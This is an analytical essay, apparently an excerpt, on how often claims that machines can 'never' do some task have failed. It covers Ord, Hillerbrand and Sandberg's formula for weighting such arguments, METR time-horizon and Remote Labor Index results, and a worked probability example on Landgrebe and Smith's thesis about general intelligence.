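| add three and five after learning only to predict text (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | Capability | Form alone gives no access to meaning | Done |
| pass every test of understanding after such training (Bender and Koller) | 2020 | Capability | Form alone gives no access to meaning | Unsettled |
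| have general intelligence (Landgrebe and Smith) | 2022 | Capability | It takes an adequate model of the whole system | Unsettled |
| deal with ill-defined problems (Jaeger) | 2023 | Capability | An algorithm works only in a world somebody has defined | Done |
| learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic time (van Rooij and colleagues) | 2024 | Capability | Human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest cases | Unsettled |

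Some of these entries are debatable. Rosen's defenders reject the program that is supposed to refute him, and Dreyfus conceded that a computer could in principle imitate a brain. But the general pattern is clear. Apart from the three proofs and the two claims that nobody can test, eleven of the sixteen claims have failed, five are unsettled, and experience has confirmed none.

### Why experience never confirms "never"

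One machine is enough to refute the claim that no machine will ever do something, but the claim stays unsettled for as long as nobody builds one. Descartes's claim that no machine could cope with every situation in life has lasted nearly four hundred years, and it still doesn't count as a success, because someone might build such a machine next year. A count of only the settled claims will therefore include only failures.

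Suppose that people have made 20 such claims, of which 12 have been refuted and 8 are unsettled. The failure rate is 100 per cent among the 12 settled claims and 60 per cent among all 20. Neither rate is the chance that a given unsettled claim is false. The count shows only that the share of false claims among the 20 is between 60 per cent, if all eight unsettled claims are true, and 100 per cent, if all eight are false.

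All the settled claims would have failed even if most claims that machines can never do something were true. Suppose that 90 out of 100 such claims are true, and that engineers have so far refuted six of the ten false ones. All six settled claims have failed, but a claim picked at random from the 100 would probably be true.

The table has 16 testable claims that nobody has proved. Eleven have failed and five are unsettled, so the failure rate is 69 per cent of all 16 and 100 per cent of the settled ones. The 69 per cent figure may be too low, since three of the five unsettled claims date from 2020 or later and have had little time to fail. It also depends on how one divides up the arguments. Descartes has two rows, as do Bender and Koller, because one part of each argument has failed and another part has not.

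Predictions that engineers will eventually do something have the opposite bias, because they can be proved right but never wrong. Nobody has yet built a machine that turns raw materials into a complete copy of itself, but a believer can always say that somebody will. The winning streak that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is therefore as one-sided as the sceptics' losing streak, and in cases like chess the same events count towards both.

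### Famous errors and repeated failures

People also remember some predictions better than others. Kelvin's remark about life is famous largely because it looks foolish now. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a 1961 discussion in which two leading AI researchers, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, tried to make John Pierce of Bell Labs more optimistic. Minsky bet that an IBM computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and "Will I live so long?" His doubts about rapid progress were sound, and hardly anyone quotes them. (He was saying "not yet" rather than "never", which is one reason he was right.)

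Many of the failures are also connected. In 1961, the year of Lucas's article, the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book arguing that Gödel's theorem rules out machine intelligence. He also argued that translation takes intuition, which computers lack. Adding Taube's two claims to the table would add very little new evidence, because he relied on much the same premises as Lucas and Bar-Hillel.

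Claims with different premises can also fail for the same reason. Six of the seven claims marked "done", all but Pasteur's, failed because of neural networks trained on large amounts of text. Each of those six arguments contained its own mistake, so together they show that people often argue badly about machines. But they are closer to one success than to six as evidence of how often engineers overcome such obstacles.

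Yudkowsky has himself warned against careless use of past cases. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he describes students who plan to finish their homework more than a week early but always finish a day or two before the deadline. Their past results are a good guide to the next assignment because the assignments are all of the same kind. He did not think the invention of farming was a similarly good guide to self-improving AI, and he called the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". He had written earlier, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result ought to be.

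That warning applies to the winning streak too, since fire, astronomy and chess have little in common. Yudkowsky could reply that his main argument is about what brains are made of and does not depend on the streak. That is a good reply, but it supports only the claim that machine intelligence is possible, not that engineers will manage to build it.

### Impossibility claims that held

The best-known claim of this kind that has held is that perpetual-motion machines are impossible. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that the law of conservation of energy predicts that every such machine will fail. The law is not a mathematical theorem, so a strict count would have to list the claim as unsettled, which seems absurd.

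The claim deserves more confidence than that because most of the evidence for it comes from other predictions of the same law, rather than from inventors' failures. People have checked countless times how fast a falling weight moves and how much heat friction produces, and the law predicts both. None of the sixteen testable claims in the table had comparable support. Wigner's claim came closest, since quantum mechanics is extremely well tested, but his result also depended on an assumption that the interactions were random.

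Impossibility claims that hold may also rule out very little. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds's argument, based on the no-free-lunch theorems, that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance. They observe that this does not rule out an algorithm that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet. The three proofs in the table are similarly limited, because none identifies anything that people can do and machines cannot.

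### Forecasts that were too early

Optimists have a poor record too, at least on dates. In the talk that contains his chess forecast, Herbert Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). He published these predictions with Allen Newell in 1958, as he confirmed in an email to Rapaport (Simon, 1998). Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

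Muehlhauser reports that in 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 32 per cent expected them in 20 to 50 years. So more than half wrongly expected such computers by 2022.

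Later accounts have exaggerated these errors, as they did Kelvin's. The most notorious forecast is a 1970 quotation in *Life* magazine, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one clear error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

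A missed date is weak evidence that something will never happen. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, evidently written around 2000, recounted the failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky and called teaching a computer to hold a true conversation an "ever-receding dream". Computers now hold conversations. The proofs of 2026 also fulfil Simon's prediction about an important theorem, though almost sixty years late. For someone making plans, an error that large can matter as much as being wrong about whether the thing is possible.

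More recent forecasters have often underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts in the tournament had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, 2.3 per cent.

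But people do not always underestimate technology, or even AI. The same people expected too much of climate technology. The superforecasters' median estimate of the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Some AI forecasts have been very accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent.

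### A study of famous AI predictions

Armstrong and colleagues tried to assess AI predictions more systematically. They counted any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction, including claims of impossibility. They looked for hidden assumptions and tried to judge each prediction by what people knew at the time. They then applied this method to five famous cases:

- the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name
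- Dreyfus's 1965 report
- Searle's 1980 paper on the Chinese Room
- Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*
- Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper on the drives that AI systems might develop.

The Dartmouth organisers thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They were the leading experts of the day and had a detailed plan, while Dreyfus had no background in the field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a sensible reader at the time should have trusted the organisers, but that Dreyfus turned out to be far more accurate.

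Machines now use language and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. The 2014 verdict of Armstrong and colleagues, that none of the tasks in the Dartmouth proposal had been completed, is therefore out of date. So the organisers' main mistake was about how long it would take. Dreyfus's view that digital computers might be near their limits looks much worse than it did in 2014.

They also drew predictions from arguments that seem to make none. They reasoned from Searle's paper that if only brain-like things understand, a machine built from brain-like components should be more likely to pass the Turing test than an ordinary computer. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge. Programs on ordinary computers have since passed a version of the test, which counts against this prediction but not against Searle's claim about understanding.

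Kurzweil's predictions show how much a score can depend on who does the scoring. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements he had made about 2009, and 42 per cent of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". In an assessment that Kurzweil commissioned, 127 of 147 predictions (86 per cent) counted as correct.

The study's statistics need more caution than its case studies. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this result to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. As a result, Kurzweil and Good were in both groups.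 Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

The sample was not very diverse either. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in a version of this collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found the more basic problem that many old forecasts are too vague to score and rarely include the forecaster's level of confidence. Claims that machines can never do something often have both faults.

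### How far doubts about AI resemble vitalism

Biologists explained a great deal about life without building any, whereas AI researchers have built programs that translate and prove theorems without being able to explain in any detail how the trained networks do it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note that the mechanics of the computers are known but the meaning of the activity inside a language model is not.

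The decline of vitalism is good evidence that living things run on ordinary physics, but weak evidence that engineers can build whatever nature has produced. The same is true of other successes in explaining nature. For example, astronomers have explained how stars shine, but nobody has built a star. The evidence about what engineers can build comes from machines that do things like play chess and translate, and most of it is recent.

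The comparison with vitalism also fits some critics of AI better than others. It is fair to those who think intelligence needs something beyond physical mechanisms. But van Rooij and colleagues accept that thought is computation, and the history of vitalism is not evidence against their doubts about finding the right program.

The track record is least helpful for claims about consciousness, because explaining how a machine works still leaves open whether it feels anything. By contrast, once biologists could explain how a cell feeds, grows and divides, few people thought there was a further question about whether it was really alive.

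Building a machine that does a task refutes the claim "machines can never do this" more directly than explaining how the task works. A vitalist could object that a theory of fermentation had left something out, but a good machine translation is proof that machines can translate.

But an explanation would be more useful for predicting what comes next. Buchner had tested what zymase depended on, so he knew it would still work after he dried it. Engineers who don't know how a network finds a proof cannot tell from the proof alone whether the same network could run a household for a week.

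## How much weight an impossibility argument deserves in a forecast

An argument that machines can never do something may contain a mistake nobody has noticed, and its conclusion may be true even if it does. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula that allows for both possibilities. They were writing about catastrophic risks, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that if a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

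The same formula covers reports that call something completely impossible. For an argument that no machine could ever do a certain thing, it becomes

P(never) = s + (1 − s)q

Here s is the chance that the argument is sound, in which case its conclusion is certain. If the argument is unsound, "never" might still be true for some other reason, and q is the chance of that. The following inputs are only illustrative. With q at 0.1,

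- if s is 0.05, P(never) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145
- if s is 0.2, P(never) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28
- if s is 0.4, P(never) = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46.

When s is 0.05, about two thirds of the total comes from q, so the choice of q matters. We can't get q from the track record, because a count of past claims depends so much on which ones have had time to fail. But if people already have the ability, ordinary matter can produce it, which is a reason to keep q low. q could reasonably be much higher for an ability that nobody has observed in anything.

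A second argument for the same conclusion raises P(never) if it is independent of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 0.2 chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36, and P(never) rises from 0.28 to about 0.42. Current arguments are rarely that independent. Several assume that a trained system cannot handle anything its training did not cover, so they all fail if that assumption is false.

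### Judging whether an argument is sound

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a background theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of the theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The predicted yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, was wrong because of the model. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

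Several of the best arguments against machines failed because their models were wrong. Wigner had the right theory, quantum mechanics, and counted his equations correctly, but he modelled an organism's interactions as random. If a forecaster puts the probability of being right at 0.99 for an argument's theory, 0.99 for its calculations and 0.2 for its model, the probability that the argument is sound is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.2, and checking the mathematics again would hardly raise it.

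A proved theorem about the task itself, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, deserves almost full weight in a forecast. An intuition deserves much less. Driesch could not imagine a machine that responded to whole sentences, but that was poor evidence that none could exist. Many arguments begin with a theorem and end with an intuition about why it matters, and their weight should then depend mostly on the intuition.

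The weight an impossibility argument deserves also depends on whether anyone has tested the premise that links the limit to the activity. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a risk estimate against the smaller, more common accidents that the same reasoning predicts. Impossibility arguments can be checked in a similar way, because a limit that keeps machines from a great ability should usually keep them from some lesser ones too. If machines already have those lesser abilities, the argument should get less weight. Guerzhoy used a version of this test when he substituted a set of photographs for human behaviour in a supposed proof and found that it would rule out something machines already do.

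Some impossibility arguments cover only one method. Dreyfus could be right that explicit rules can't capture everyday skill and still give little reason to expect that computers will never have it. Suppose a forecaster in 1965 was 80 per cent sure that he was right about rules, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that explicit rules were the only way to program a computer. TheChance that the argument ruled out everyday skill for all computers would then have been 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent.

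Finally, the limit may apply to people as well. If the same reasoning would show that people cannot do something they plainly do, it contains a mistake, unless its author can name a relevant difference between people and machines. Lucas's argument, for example, depended on people being able to know that a complicated system of rules is consistent, and he had no good reason to think they could.

These considerations overlap, so a forecaster who lowers s because a premise is untested should not lower it again because the same premise rests on intuition.

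### Updating on what machines have done

Progress towards an ability is evidence about whether machines can reach it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times more likely the progress would be if the ability were reachable than if it were not. Suppose it would be five times more likely, and the probability that machines will never reach the ability was 0.28 before taking the progress into account. The odds of never reaching it were then 0.28 to 0.72. The progress reduces those odds by a factor of five, to 0.056 to 0.72, so the new probability is 0.056 ÷ (0.056 + 0.72), or about 0.07.

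People disagree about the factor of five because a technology can improve steadily for a long time and still have a real limit. Aeroplanes flew higher and higher in the first half of the twentieth century, but no propeller plane could have reached the Moon, because propellers need air. Someone who thinks AI faces a limit of that kind would expect scores to rise anyway and would use a factor close to 1, while someone who thinks the limit should have stopped machines long ago would use a much larger one.

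A forecaster can also easily count the same progress several times. If ten tests were independent and each had a factor of five, their combined factor would be nearly ten million. But one better model will raise all ten scores at once, so the true combined factor is far smaller.

### How long a task machines can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, produces one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, mostly in software, then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. The model itself may take a different amount of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons at 80 per cent reliability,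 which are shorter because the model has to succeed more often.

The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year.

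METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An earlier note by METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out no cut at all or one as large as 60 per cent.

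Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in time horizons less impressive than it looked, but it doesn't account for the recent growth, which comes from longer tasks.

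An argument that no machine could finish a day's work on software would now be wrong. It is harder to say how much a 27-hour time horizon on METR's software tasks shows about abilities those tasks do not measure.

### Tasks that are hard to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. They have begun testing agents on long, messy jobs, including research. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

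Such a gap may arise because developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. This method works best when a computer can check the result immediately, as it can for a program or a calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up.

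METR's results partly fit this reading. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

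Work inside AI companies may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons projected from general capability scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to distrust the projections, but not to expect progress to stop, and Naam calls the real capabilities impressive.

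The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to less tidy work. Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025), and evaluators judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

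This is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months on work that has no single right answer, so progress extends beyond tasks a computer can grade. But the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects, and a freelance project comes with instructions and a definite product. Deciding which project is worth doing is a different skill, closer to what METR's models did badly when designing evaluations.

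Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their tests with better models, so they are not arguing for "never". Their evidence is a reason to use a smaller factor for claims about open-ended work. For a claim about an ability such as choosing good research questions, METR's software results might justify a factor only slightly above 1.

### A worked example

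Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence, which here means responding adequately to new situations (see "Present-day arguments that general intelligence is mathematically out of reach"). Their thesis is a good case for applying the whole method because it is meant to cover every computer and every way of programming one.

A forecaster can estimate s, the probability that the argument is sound, by assigning a probability to each of its two premises. The first is that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of the whole system that produces human intelligence. This may well be true, since the system is enormously complicated, so 0.5 seems fair. The second is that general intelligence requires such a model. No theorem establishes this, and people cope with new situations without an adequate model of their surroundings. A sceptic might give the second premise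 0.1, someone who finds it plausible 0.4, and a firm supporter 0.8. Multiplying each figure by 0.5 gives an s of 0.05, 0.2 or 0.4.

These values should not depend on what AI systems have done since 2021, when Landgrebe and Smith argued that AI models could not emulate human dialogue. Otherwise the same successes would count twice, first by lowering s and then as evidence.

The evidence includes the time horizons, the Remote Labor Index and the failure of that prediction about dialogue. Landgrebe and Smith would want a factor close to 1 for the test scores. They accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, and cite language models' mostly correct grammar as an example. They can therefore expect some progress even if general intelligence is out of reach. They also cite a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect whether test questions had leaked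 into a model's training data.

Those are fair reasons to discount some scores. The dialogue prediction deserves more weight, because they chose it themselves and it followed from the same reasoning as the larger thesis. So a combined factor between two and five seems reasonable. The table uses a q of 0.1 throughout.

| Chance that the link is true | s | P(never) before the evidence | After a factor of 2 | After a factor of 5 |
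|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The top row looks closest to the truth, because the link is the weakest part of the argument. On that row, the chance that no machine can achieve general intelligence is between 3 and 8 per cent, and most of it comes from q, the possibility of some obstacle that Landgrebe and Smith did not identify. Even a firm supporter of the link who accepts the smaller factor ends up at 30 per cent. A forecaster using that factor would have to start above two thirds to stay above one half.

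### Turning "never" into dated predictions

A claim of "never" has no deadline, but we can learn something sooner from dated predictions. A useful prediction names the ability, the test, the score that counts as success, the date and a probability.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes her January 2026 forecast of the best 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

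The March estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model. METR has since added harder tasks. Its November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's median, but the comparison is loose because the tasks are different. A prediction that depends on a test should therefore state what happens if the test becomes too easy or its makers replace it.

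The thesis about general intelligence could lead to predictions such as these:

- By the end of 2028, expert reviewers who do not know which papers AI agents wrote will accept the agents' papers less than half as often as those by human researchers.
- By the end of 2030, no robot will be able to run an unfamiliar household for a week without human help in at least eight out of ten homes that its developer did not choose.

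Both sides should agree on the details before the test, including what counts as help. Otherwise the loser can decide afterwards that reviewing papers or running a household never required general intelligence.

Suppose a forecaster puts P(never), the probability that general intelligence is unreachable, at 0.28. The forecaster also thinks that a robot has a 40 per cent chance of passing the household test by 2030 if general intelligence is reachable, and a 2 per cent chance if it is not. If a robot passes, P(never) falls to about 0.02, because a pass is 20 times as likely if general intelligence is reachable. If no robot passes by 2030, P(never) rises only to about 0.39, because that result is only about 1.6 times as likely if general intelligence is unreachable.

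Failure by 2030 would be even weaker evidence of a limit if people who think the ability is reachable had not expected it by then. Suppose a machine with no limit in its way had only a 5 per cent chance of passing by 2030. Failure would then be 98 per cent likely with the limit and 95 per cent likely without it, and the probability of 0.28 would rise by less than one percentage point.

### What a refutation leaves open

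Suppose critics refute an impossibility argument completely, so that s is 0. With q at 0.1, P(never) is still 0.1. The refutation removes one reason to expect "never" and leaves every other reason in place. It also gives no date. To forecast when machines will have an ability, a forecaster needs a second estimate:

P(by a date) = (1 − P(never)) × P(by that date, if reachable)

If an ability would have a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 if it is reachable at all, lowering P(never) from 0.28 to 0.07 raises the overall chance from about 22 per cent to about 28. With P(never) at 0.07, doubling the 30 per cent to 60 raises the overall chance to about 56. For near dates, a forecaster therefore usually gains more from studying the pace of progress than from settling whether the ability is possible.

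Trends such as METR's are useful for that second estimate. If the best horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 270 hours a year later, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. That forecast would cover only software tasks with checkable answers, so it could not be used to predict when a robot could run a household.
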